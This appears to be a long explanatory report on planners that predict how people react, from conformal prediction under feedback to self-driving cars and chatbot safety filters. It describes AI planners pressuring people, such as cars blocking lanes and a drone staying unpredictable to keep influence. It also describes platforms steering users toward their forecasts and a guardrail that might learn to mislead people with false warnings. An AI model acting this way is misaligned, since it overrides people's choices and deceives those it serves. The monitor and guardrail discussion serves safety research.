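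Researchers describe such feedback with a distribution map, a function that gives the behavior resulting from each predictor the system might use. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best one for the behavior it produces. Retraining it on new data then leaves it unchanged, so the system is at an equilibrium. In the example with the circles, the stable radius is 0.8 meters. A stable predictor needn't be the best overall, because a different one might lead to behavior that is easier to predict.

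The standard theory also assumes that people have no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each predictor as if it were the first. Pedestrians who learn over several months that robotaxis always stop may start stepping out in front of them, even if the software stays the same. If they do, the errors from the first month won't reliably predict those in the sixth, and the designer can't find the problem by looking for a change in the plan.

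*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applied the idea of an equilibrium to simulated vehicles. Binny and Dixit recalibrated the sets over several rounds, each time blending the new radius with the old one to avoid sudden changes. For comparison, they also calibrated the sets once, using recordings of vehicles that did not account for uncertainty.

With two vehicles, the sets calibrated once were much too wide. They missed 0.3% of positions, against a target of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes deadlocked. The vehicle using the sets reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of trials, compared with 96.5% after repeated recalibration. With three vehicles that all used prediction sets, the sets calibrated once were too narrow, missing 40.4% of positions against a target of 10%. So a designer can't correct for feedback by always widening the sets or always narrowing them.

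Binny and Dixit reduced the miss rate with three vehicles to 11.0% by recalibrating repeatedly, and to 7.1% by also retraining the predictor. But their guarantee applies only once behavior has settled. With recalibration alone, the predicted sets for three vehicles began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds. The guarantee from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues covers the rounds before behavior settles, but it requires a bound on people's reactions.

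Other systems may be updating at the same time. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, widened the safety margins of a team of ground and flying robots before each update. In a simulated formation, this kept coverage above 90%, but without the widening, coverage fell below the target. Coverage for the flying robots also fell below the target when each robot adjusted its own margin and ignored changes in the others' margins. Robotaxi companies sharing a city's streets face a similar problem if they don't know when competitors update their software.

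### When more data cannot help

With enough data, a designer can usually bring coverage close to its target. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, proved that this is no longer true in general if feedback is too strong. They measure its strength by a number *L*, the sensitivity, which satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(D(f), D(g)\big) \le L \cdot d(f,g)$$

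for any two predictors *f* and *g*. Here *D*(*f*) is the distribution of outcomes when the system uses *f*, and *d* is the distance between the predictors. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

Suppose a store's predictor is a single number, the forecast probability that a customer will accept an offer. If *L* is 0.5, raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 can change the real chance of acceptance by at most 5 percentage points. *L* has a definite value only once the designer has chosen how to measure the distance between predictors.

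Mahrous and Di Pietro also give an example from lending. If getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying it, moving the bank's cutoff changes repayment only for applicants whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs. *L* is the size of the effect multiplied by the density of applicants near the cutoff. If the effect is 20 percentage points and each hundredth of the score range contains 3% of applicants, the density is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 and *L* is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

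The impossibility result applies when *L* is 1 or more. For any method and any amount of data, there is an environment with that sensitivity in which the method fails. Either the coverage at equilibrium is below the target, or the prediction set is trivial, meaning it always includes every possible outcome.

#### Why the threshold is 1

The proof compares two nearly identical environments that lead to opposite outcomes. In the first, customers accept slightly more often than the store forecasts, and in the second, slightly less often. If the difference is 0.01 percentage points, a forecast of 50% leads to an acceptance rate of 50.01% in the first environment and 49.99% in the second.

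After 1,000 customers, the expected number of acceptances differs by 0.2 between the two environments, while chance typically moves the number by about 16, so the store can't tell which environment it is in. Trying other forecasts doesn't help, because the two acceptance rates never differ by more than 0.02 percentage points.

In the first environment, customers keep accepting slightly more often than forecast, so each retraining raises the forecast a little until it settles at 99.99%. In the second, it settles at 0.01%. The only useful set with 90% coverage is {accept} at the first equilibrium and {decline} at the second. A method that can't distinguish the environments must either risk the wrong set or include both responses. With more data, the store could detect a difference of this size, but the proof would still work with a smaller difference.

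#### The cost below the threshold

If *L* is below 1, useful sets with nearly the target coverage are possible, but they take more data. Compared with a setting without feedback, the amount grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}$$

This is 4 times as much data at *L* = 0.5 and 100 times as much at *L* = 0.9.

Feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the real acceptance rate is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the forecast. The forecast is correct at 0.5, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the constant is 0.06 instead of 0.05, the correct forecast is 0.6. A change of one percentage point in the constant moves the correct forecast by ten, so the designer has to measure the constant ten times as precisely as the forecast needs to be, which takes about 100 times as many observations.

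These factors leave out logarithmic terms. Mahrous and Di Pietro also have an algorithm that needs close to this much data, but it only works for mathematically well-behaved prediction problems. Their more general algorithm can need 1,000 times as much data at *L* = 0.9.

A test of the idea used a public credit-scoring dataset and simulated applicants who changed their details in response to the predictor. As the applicants reacted more strongly, the coverage of sets calibrated on the original data fell well below 90%. Retraining the predictor and then calibrating on new data kept coverage close to 90% but made the sets wider.

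### What the theorem means for a planner

Planning with sets may still work in a particular environment where people react strongly. The theorem shows only that no method works in every environment with a given *L*, and a designer who knows more about how people react can use that knowledge.

The result also concerns the equilibrium, which may take many rounds of retraining to reach. In the example with the two environments, each retraining moves the forecast by only 0.01 percentage points, so getting from 50% to either end would take about 5,000 rounds. The store can collect new data under its current predictor and calibrate on them, which gives conformal prediction its usual coverage whatever *L* is. This works as long as the predictor stays in use and the new set doesn't change how customers behave.

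That last condition usually fails for a robot. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's setting, people react to the predictor, and the system adds the set afterwards without affecting them. A robot's set determines its path, so changing the radius changes what people do even if the predictor stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the car and the pedestrian. *L* and κ also aren't interchangeable, although 1 is an important value for both. *L* is about changes in probability, while κ compares two distances, so a gain of 0.6 doesn't mean that *L* is 0.6.

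A trivial set is also more useful to a robot than to a store. The store learns nothing from a set that contains both "accept" and "decline". For a pedestrian, the trivial set is every place she could physically reach, and a robot can sometimes plan around that, though it may freeze in a crowd.

The theorem's practical advice still applies. If feedback is too strong, a designer should weaken it instead of collecting more data. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest limiting how much the predictor changes decisions. A robot that always stays at least 2 meters from people, even when its circles are small, gives them less reason to change their behavior after each update.

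Probabilities are more reliable than sets in one respect. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a 2025 proof by Juan Perdomo that a predictor can keep its probabilities calibrated across many groups of people, however strong the feedback. Calibrated probabilities may be enough for a planner that averages over responses, but a worst-case planner can't tell from them which responses it can safely leave out.

### Limiting the loss at every step

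A designer may care less about how often a response falls outside the set than about how much harm results. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep the average loss, as defined by the designer, below a limit while a system gradually becomes less cautious.

Their example is a lender that approves applications automatically if the predicted risk is low and sends the rest to a person. A threshold between 0 and 1 sets how cautious the system is. At 1, a person reviews everything, so automatic approval can't cause any losses. The lender then lowers the threshold in steps. A new threshold is acceptable if

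$$\text{measured loss} + \text{sampling allowance} + \tau \times \text{size of the step} \le \text{limit}$$

The measured loss is the loss the new threshold would have produced with the applicants already on record. The last term on the left accounts for applicants behaving differently once the threshold changes, and τ must be at least as large as the true strength of the feedback.

Suppose the limit is 0.30, the sampling allowance is 0.03 and τ is 1.4. If a threshold of 0.83 would have produced a loss of 0.02, the total is 0.02 + 0.03 + 1.4 × 0.17 = 0.288, which is below the limit, so the lender can use that threshold. It then collects data on how applicants respond and calculates the next step, stopping when the steps become too small to matter.

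Li and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, the average loss stays within the limit at every step and ends close to it. In their simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough for automatic approval. The guarantee held whenever τ was large enough for the proof to apply, and for some smaller values. Larger values slowed the method because it took smaller steps.

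This guarantee covers the whole process, not only the equilibrium, but it limits the average loss. A low average loss doesn't in general mean that a prediction set contains the actual response 90% of the time. For some purposes, the average is more useful. For example, if the designer of the simulated car counted the pedestrian's detour as a loss, the method could in principle limit the average detour the car causes.

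As with κ, someone has to supply the strength of the feedback before the system has measured it, and Li and colleagues say this strength is typically unknown. The method also needs a starting point with no loss. A lender can start by sending every application to a person, but a car in traffic may have no such option, since even standing still can block an ambulance.

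## How planners gain by narrowing people's options

A planner that can predict how people will react to its plans can choose a plan to produce a particular reaction. If it judges plans by their worst possible outcome, it often does best with plans that leave people few ways to react. The worst-case rule creates this incentive even if nobody designed the planner to influence people.

### Why a smaller set is worth more

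At the junction, adding a response to the prediction set could lower an action's worst payoff but never raise it. Removing responses has the opposite effect. Let *C* be a prediction set and *C*′ what is left of it after some responses have gone. As long as the payoffs stay the same,

$$\min_{h \in C'} u(a,h) \;\ge\; \min_{h \in C} u(a,h)$$

because every response in *C*′ was already in *C*. The worst payoff rises if the worst response goes, along with any others that are equally bad. Otherwise it stays where it was.

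A planner can use this fact if its own action changes the set. Let *C*(*a*) be the responses that remain possible after action *a*. The rule becomes

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \min_{h \in C(a)} \; u(a,h)$$

An action can now score well because its payoffs are good or because it leaves the person few responses.

Suppose the car at the junction has a fourth action, "block", in which the car pulls far enough across the main road to close the lane, then finishes its turn once the other driver has stopped. She can't continue or accelerate without hitting the car, so the planner predicts that she will yield. The payoff is 6, less than the 10 for going, because the maneuver is slow.

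| Set if the car doesn't block | Best other action | Its worst payoff | Worst payoff of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {yield} | Go | 10 | 6 | Go |
| {yield, continue} | Creep | 1 | 6 | Block |
| {yield, continue, accelerate} | Wait | 0 | 6 | Block |

A planner that is sure the driver will yield gains nothing from blocking the lane. The two more cautious planners block it, and the most cautious one gains the most. Designers widen prediction sets to prevent reckless plans, but a wider set also gives a car that can block the lane more reason to do so. Blocking also lets a frozen car move, since it no longer has to wait for a driver who might accelerate.

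The other driver goes from three options to one. This loss doesn't affect the planner's choice, because *u* is the car's payoff and the formula doesn't include hers.

### If she doesn't stop

The other driver may be distracted, or the road may be wet. Let *p* be the chance that she fails to yield to a car that blocks her, and let the crash cost 100 as before. Blocking is then worth, on average,

$$6(1-p) - 100p = 6 - 106p$$

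Creeping guarantees a payoff of 1 against the set {yield, continue}. Blocking is worse than creeping if *p* is above 5/106 (about 4.7%). A set with 95% coverage can leave out a response that happens 5% of the time, so the planner could meet its coverage target and still make the wrong choice.

Wang and Dobriban's correction, which subtracts an amount for responses outside the predicted set, doesn't remove the incentive to narrow people's options. At 95% coverage, the lowest average payoff is 0.7 for blocking, 0 for waiting and −0.05 for creeping, so the car still blocks. Creeping's guarantee also fails if the driver accelerates. The car would wait only if coverage fell below about 94.3%.

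The planner may also underestimate *p* if it relies on a conditional prediction, which would make blocking look safer than it is.

### Planners that use averages

An averaging planner has a weaker reason to remove responses. Suppose an action has an average payoff of μ, and one response has probability *q* and payoff *v*. If that response disappears and the others keep their relative probabilities, the average changes by

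$$\frac{q(\mu - v)}{1-q}$$

This is positive only if *v* is below μ, so the planner gains only by removing responses that are worse than its average. For creeping, with the earlier forecast of 70% yielding, 28% continuing and 2% accelerating, the results are:

| Response removed | Worst payoff of creeping | Average payoff of creeping |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 2.68 |
| Accelerate | 1 | 3.14 |
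| Continue | −20 | 3.33 |
| Yield | −20 | −0.40 |

Preventing the driver from yielding would lower an averaging planner's score for its plan, but not a worst-case planner's, because that score depends only on the worst predicted response. A worst-case planner therefore has no incentive to preserve even the responses that help it.

The averaging planner would still block if it predicted she would always stop, because 6 is more than 2.68. But it takes the risk of failure into account, so it doesn't block once *p* is above about 3.1%. Replacing sets with probabilities therefore reduces the incentive to block but doesn't eliminate it.

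All of these results follow from invented payoffs. They show what the rules favor, but not how often real cars narrow people's options.

### Paying to reduce uncertainty

Researchers in robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that deals with worst-case decisions, have studied sets that depend on the decision for other reasons. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) gives the example of choosing a route through a road network. Each road can turn out up to 50% longer than normal, but the total lengthening is limited, so it can affect one road fully or several partly. The planner can protect one road, which cuts its maximum lengthening to 10%.

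| What the planner does | Normal length | Worst-case length |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the route that is normally shortest | 95 | 127 |
| Takes the route with the best worst case | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Protects one road, then does the same | 95.3 | 108.1 |

In one of Nohadani and Sharma's examples, protecting a road changes which route is best. They call this kind of intervention "proactive uncertainty control" and present it as a way to make worst-case planning less conservative. Their other examples include medical tests that improve a diagnosis and measurements that cost more but are more accurate.

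Reinforcing a road takes nothing away from anyone. But the same mathematics applies when the uncertain quantity is a person's behavior, and reducing uncertainty can then mean restricting what that person does. Nohadani and Sharma don't discuss that case. They prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty does little to protect people at a junction, where a planner only has to compare four actions.

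A planner usually has to give something up to reduce uncertainty. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) describes models in which the decision-maker incurs "hedging costs" to shrink the range of individual unknowns. In the junction example, a car with the set {yield, continue} would accept a penalty of almost 5 to close the lane, since it would still end up with more than 1.

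Some decision-makers may want predictability for its own sake. *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) considers a decision-maker who would give up some worst-case performance for other benefits, such as more predictable results. A planner with that preference could narrow people's options even when doing so didn't improve its worst case.

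### Cars that plan through other people's reactions

Most self-driving research once treated other cars as moving obstacles to avoid. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead built a planner that chooses its actions for their effect on the driver. It solves

$$u_R^{*} = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^{*}(x_0, u_R)\big)$$

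Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the current situation, *u*<sub>*R*</sub> is the robot car's sequence of actions and *R*<sub>*R*</sub> is its reward. The term *u*<sub>*H*</sub><sup>*</sup> is the response that would be best for the human driver, under a reward function that the researchers inferred from examples of driving. For each plan, the car predicts the driver's response and then calculates its own reward.

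The calculation produced several tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down. It blocked two lanes so that she would move to a third. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly so that she would go first. For comparison, Sadigh and colleagues show a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind her.

When the car backs up at the stop sign, it influences the driver by making it clear that she can go, but she can still choose to wait. Blocking two lanes is pressure, meaning influence that makes a person's other options harder, riskier or unavailable. The same formula produced both behaviors because it scores only the result for the car.

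The researchers' user study suggests that the car can change real people's behavior in the ways it plans. A follow-up paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that such a car is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles. The car can also test a driver to learn about her, for example by inching into an intersection to see whether she lets it through.

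These cars show that a planner can discover blocking by itself once it has a model of how people react. However, they plan around a single predicted response, so they aren't evidence about planning for the worst case in a set of predicted responses.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) comes even closer to the junction example. In its simulation, an automated car first finds out how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If she wants to go faster than a cutoff, such as 23 m/s, the car heads for the widest gap in the next lane and brakes in front of her. She then changes lanes because the car has slowed down, though the study presents the manoeuvre as help and she may be better off in the faster lane.

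A planner can also aim to benefit traffic as a whole. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes that automated cars steer human drivers into an arrangement of lanes that lets the road carry more vehicles. It notes that maximizing the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the human driver's actions, where "manipulate" loosely means having any effect on them.

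*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of Sadigh's research, describes the goal as influencing people "toward safer outcomes". But a planner pursues that goal only if its reward includes it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that planners based on game theory were making cars more aggressive, and proposed adding courtesy to what they optimize. Researchers may also miss the effect on other drivers. According to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), studies proposing new controllers tend to focus on measures centered on the automated car.

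### When drivers learn to resist

A driver who brakes the first time a car cuts in may not brake the tenth time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), using a simulated car that planned much as Sadigh's did. They rewarded the car for slowing the human driver down and penalized it for collisions. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

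The car's planner assumed that the human's penalty for a collision was 100 points, while the car's own was 10. It could therefore predict that she would give way to avoid a collision that would be much worse for her than for the car.

Each participant met the automated car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing whether to yield or try to pass. The online participants passed the car more often at the end than at the beginning, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The drivers also got farther along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practiced without the car until they drove at expert level, so getting better at the simulator probably doesn't explain much of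 the change.

In the junction example, *p* rises as drivers gain experience with the car. Blocking might be worthwhile when only 2% of drivers fail to yield, but no longer worthwhile after they have met the car a few dozen times. If the planner still expected {yield} by then, its predicted set would be too narrow.

Sagheb and colleagues tried to keep the influence from fading. They reasoned that people resist a robot once they can predict it, so they rewarded a drone for keeping people uncertain about its goals. The drone had to cross the path of 11 participants carrying blocks across a room. It sometimes backed off while a person was still far away and sometimes only when the person was close. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time backing away than a drone using the earlier planning method.

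The last experiment used a fuller version of the idea, in which the car models how its current behavior will change the person's strategy later. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of an automated car, meeting each version 60 times. One used the earlier method, one added random noise to it, and one used the new model. The new version held drivers back more than the other two. It had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the version with noise on the highway. Participants found it harder to predict and said they had to change their own driving more.

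The in-person participants were mostly young and came from one university, and crashing in the simulator only lowered a participant's score. People on a real road might give way for longer, or they might get angry. Still, the experiments suggest that a robot can keep pressuring people by being hard to predict, which is worrying because people may not learn to protect themselves.

### Making people easier to predict

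An online platform can narrow the range of people's behavior without blocking any options. Data scientists usually reduce prediction errors by improving the forecast. Shmueli and Tafti point out in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) that a platform can also reduce these errors by pushing people's behavior toward the forecast.

In the standard theory, average squared error has three parts. The model may have the wrong form (bias), it may have had too little data (variance), and people may vary in ways it can't predict (noise). The theory assumes that the platform doesn't influence the behavior between making the forecast and checking it.

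Suppose a store predicts how much each customer will spend, and 90% of its predictions are within $20. It then uses discounts, reminders and page layout to move every customer's spending halfway toward the predicted amount. This halves all the errors, so conformal prediction now gives a range of $10 either side instead of $20, still with 90% coverage. The store has no new information about its customers, but a worst-case planner can use the narrower range to act more boldly.

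The improvement lasts only as long as the steering does. Shmueli and Tafti warn that businesses that buy a platform's predictions may find them less accurate in use. In another of their examples, the maker of a stress-reduction app might buy forecasts of which users are at high risk of mental health problems. The maker wants to help those users and so make the forecasts wrong, but the platform could lower its error by making the high-risk predictions come true.

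Shmueli and Tafti cite the law professor Frank Pasquale, who worried that Facebook would have a financial interest in making its predictions about users come true. They say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. They contribute a notation for studying it, based on the "do" that marks an imposed action in interventional prediction.

### Why a car may need to push

A car that never puts pressure on others has problems too, because it loses every conflict once everyone knows it will always give way. Game theorists describe the basic conflict as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other on a road with room for one. Each would like the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. A driver who visibly can't swerve wins, because the other then has only one sensible response. Blocking the lane works in much the same way.

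Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, modeled what happens when people meet such cars repeatedly. In each encounter, the human and the automated car are either cautious or aggressive. At an intersection with stop signs, the human's rewards are:

| | Automated car is cautious | Automated car is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Human is cautious | 65.5 | 17.9 |
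| Human is aggressive | 96.8 | −69.2 |

If the automated car plans for the worst case and is always cautious, the human gets a reward of 96.8 for being aggressive and 65.5 for being cautious. Zhang and colleagues proved that people who follow their own short-term reward will then gradually become aggressive until no one is cautious. The result holds for three standard models of how strategies spread through a population, and for any mixture of them.

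The effect on safety depends on the situation. The table shows the risk of an undesirable event, such as a crash, before and after people start to exploit the cautious car.

| Situation | Both cautious | Human aggressive | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection with stop signs | 0.078% | 0.109% | +40% |
| Narrow road with hazards | 0.147% | 0.134% | −9% |
| Lane change | 0.058% | 0.073% | +26% |
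| Lane change at high speed | 0.057% | 0.044% | −23% |

Exploitation makes two of the situations more dangerous and the other two safer. It can improve safety on a road where rocks might fall, for example, because two polite drivers spend longer in danger while they work out who goes first. The study's warning about worst-case planning therefore applies only to some kinds of encounter.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the automated car should sometimes be aggressive too. With the rewards above, a human earns more by driving cautiously if the car is cautious less than about 74% of the time. When the car is cautious 80% of the time, an aggressive human earns 64 and a cautious one 56. At 70%, the aggressive human earns 47 and the cautious one 51. If everyone then drives cautiously, the risk at the intersection is about 0.086%, a fifth lower than with a car that always gives way.

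This deterrent also harms people who were never going to exploit the car. In about a quarter of their encounters, the car pushes ahead of them and they earn 17.9 instead of 65.5. The drone that randomly varied when it backed off used a similar tactic, but to cross the room faster.

No people took part in this study. Its numbers come from simulating two vehicles meeting on a narrow road with gravel beside it, and the modeled humans ignore the risk of rare crashes when choosing how to drive. Drivers who worry about crashes would exploit the car less. Zhang and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, though not from driving. In an experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, bots always cooperated with the people in a network, and most of those people eventually stopped cooperating with the bots.

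### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo's cars used to give way so readily that people in San Francisco took advantage of them or avoided getting stuck behind them. Bindley reported in The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that this had changed (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

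Ludwick's main reason for making Waymo's cars more assertive was traffic flow. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that assertiveness was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the road. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line but also forbids obstructing traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. He didn't say how the cars plan, so we can't attribute the change to worst-case planning or prediction sets.

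Some passengers liked the result. One woman who had avoided taking Waymos downtown told Bindley that they now maneuvered as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars very closely. People outside the cars had more complaints. A pedestrian said that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

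Not all of these complaints describe a car limiting other people's options. Going around a parked truck doesn't restrict other drivers if the opposite lane is clear. Setting off out of turn makes the next driver wait, and accelerating close behind a pedestrian could make him hurry or hesitate to cross in front of the next Waymo. The U-turn was illegal but, as far as the article describes it, put no pressure on anyone.

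Drivers now have many more chances to learn how Waymo's cars behave. The New York Times (2026), in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, reported in August that the company's fleet had grown from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000. According to the same article, a Waymo entered a highway construction zone in May, swerved through traffic cones and sped past workers while police shouted at it to stop. Waymo recalled the software and took its cars off freeways, then resumed freeway trips in several areas in late July. Driving into a closed lane is a different fault from pressing other drivers to give way, so the incident is weak evidence on whether assertive driving is dangerous.

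Waymo's injury record is good. The company reported that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Bindley's article, and 94% fewer, according to The New York Times eight months later. Neither figure separates miles driven before and after the cars became assertive, so they can't isolate the effect of the change, but they give no sign that it made the cars more dangerous overall.

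Crash counts also leave out cases in which a car successfully pressures another driver into yielding. If the car cuts in and the driver brakes in time, no crash is recorded, and the encounter looks the same in the statistics as one in which she chose to let the car in.

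## Dialogue systems that plan around predicted replies

A chatbot's messages affect what people do next. When a planner chooses those messages, its prediction set contains the user's possible replies and what she might do away from the screen. Bajcsy and Fisac worked out how such a planner could keep a conversation safe. They also argued that planning with sets is harder to exploit for manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgment.

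### A child, a bowl and a microwave

In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells her to take a bowl, she may pick a metal one and put it in the microwave, where it can start a fire. A program that looks for harmful text would let the instruction through because the words "take a bowl" are harmless.

Bajcsy and Fisac describe the conversation as a game with these parts:

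| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | The system's summary of the conversation and of what may be true | A child is cooking, and her bowl could be metal |
| Prediction set | The actions the system allows for, given its internal state | She takes a glass bowl, takes a metal bowl or asks a question |
| Failure set | The internal states that the system classifies as possible harm | A metal bowl may be in the running microwave |
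| Safe set | The states from which some strategy avoids failure, whatever she does within the prediction set | The chatbot can still warn her in time |

Failure here means violating a critical need, such as avoiding burns or keeping one's savings. Designers can write these needs as general rules or rely on the model's common sense. A user can also state a need, such as avoiding a food she is allergic to, or the system can infer one from her behavior. To illustrate common sense, Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helped a child make popcorn. GPT-4's output flagged that the bowl might not be safe to microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal.

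Let ℓ(*z*) be the safety margin in internal state *z*, which is negative when *z* is in the failure set. The value of the starting state is

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi} \; \min_{\eta} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z_t)$$

Here π is the chatbot's strategy for the whole conversation, and η is the strategy of an imagined adversary who controls the child but must stay within the prediction set. The last minimum is the value at the worst moment of the conversation, so a good ending can't make up for a fire in the middle. The starting state is safe if *V* is zero or more.

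### The safety filter

A chatbot that followed only the safest strategy would be too cautious to help anyone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let an ordinary chatbot write the messages and put a safety filter between it and the user. The filter has three parts:

1. The fallback is a strategy that only tries to avoid failure.
2. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still avoid failure after the chatbot's proposed message.
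3. The switch sends the message if it passes the check, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one.

Suppose the chatbot proposes "take a bowl". If the child will certainly describe the bowl before heating it, the filter allows the message because the fallback can warn her on the next turn. If she might start the microwave without replying, that warning would come too late, so the filter replaces the message with advice to take a microwave-safe bowl.

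Bajcsy and Fisac proved that if the monitor finds the fallback safe at the start, the conversation never enters the failure set. This holds for any messages the chatbot proposes, as long as the person's responses stay within the prediction set.

The theorem doesn't apply if the user does something outside the predicted set. A child who has never heard the phrase "microwave-safe" may take the metal bowl anyway, and the system may have dropped that response from its set after giving the advice. The theorem also doesn't establish how often people stay within the set, so a designer would have to measure that separately.

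The monitor must also correctly assess what the fallback can achieve. Because the failure set consists of the system's internal states, a chatbot that doesn't detect that it has hurt someone can satisfy the theorem while doing harm. Bajcsy and Fisac expect filters built from learned components to offer only statistical assurances, which allow rare disasters.

### A guardrail trained on consequences

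Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) implemented the filter as ReGuard in *From Refusal to Recovery*. ReGuard predicts whether an action will lead to failure later and can propose another action instead. Most guardrails for language models classify an output and block it if it looks unsafe.

The team started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained it by trial and error in simulators. The training signal was the distance from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The basic rule for scoring an action *a* is

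$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\}$$

where *s*′ is the next situation, *z*′ is the next internal state and γ is a number just below 1. Taking the minimum preserves the smallest margin along the way, so the score can warn of a crash that is several steps off but already unavoidable. In the driving tests, the team also rewarded reaching the goal.

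ReGuard has the filter's monitor, fallback and switch, but this formula has no minimum over human responses, so ReGuard doesn't plan for the worst case over a prediction set.

#### Driving and shopping

In the driving test, a model read a description of a simulated car's position and two obstacles, then chose to steer left, right or straight on. The table shows how well different models steered by themselves. An action was recoverable if the best possible driving afterwards could still have avoided a failure, and the last column gives the share of recoverable actions that the models wrongly rejected.

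| Model | Reached the goal | Failed | Recoverable actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact knowledge of the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 1% |
| Same small model, trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 3% |

ReGuard did well for a small model, but its monitor rejected only 56% of the actions from which the system's fallback failed to recover. The theorem assumes that the monitor rejects all such actions.

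The team then used ReGuard to protect three other language models while they drove in the simulation. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used flag-and-block guardrail that they retrained for this task. ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three models. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, and a real car at speed can't end a trip that way.

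Giving LlamaGuard a fallback hardly raised its success rate. It had learned to flag actions that would cause a crash on the next step, when it was often too late to steer away.

In the shopping test, the model could remove up to five items from a cart before checkout to bring the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without special training. Three small Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the models, and the test involved no human responses.

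#### Persuading a simulated driver

The third test comes closest to a conversation. Another language model played a human driver, and ReGuard could influence the car only by giving advice. In one version, the simulated driver followed advice only if it seemed urgent.

| Simulated driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failures alone | Failures with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
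| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Responds only to urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The researchers told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so the test measured how well ReGuard could get the driver to listen. For the driver who needed urgency, ReGuard stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the suggested action in capital letters.

That advice was sensible because the obstacle was real. But the training signal measured only what happened to the car, so a false warning would have scored as well as a true one if it led to the same outcome. A guardrail trained this way could learn to mislead people in order to keep them safe.

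The method also needs a simulator that detects harm reliably, which Pandya and colleagues say remains an open problem in many areas. A simulator can easily detect a collision, but predicting whether financial advice will ruin someone two years later is much harder, especially when simulated users already differ from real ones in ordinary chats.

Pandya's thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), places this work within a broader approach to safety, centred on the idea that an AI system should model its influence on people and use that influence to keep them safe. In a related robotics study, *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy allowed a robot to be "maximally influential" only when it had a safe backup action. The backup protects people from collisions but doesn't protect their option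 sets, so a robot could still push its way through if it could stop in time.

### When caution becomes refusal

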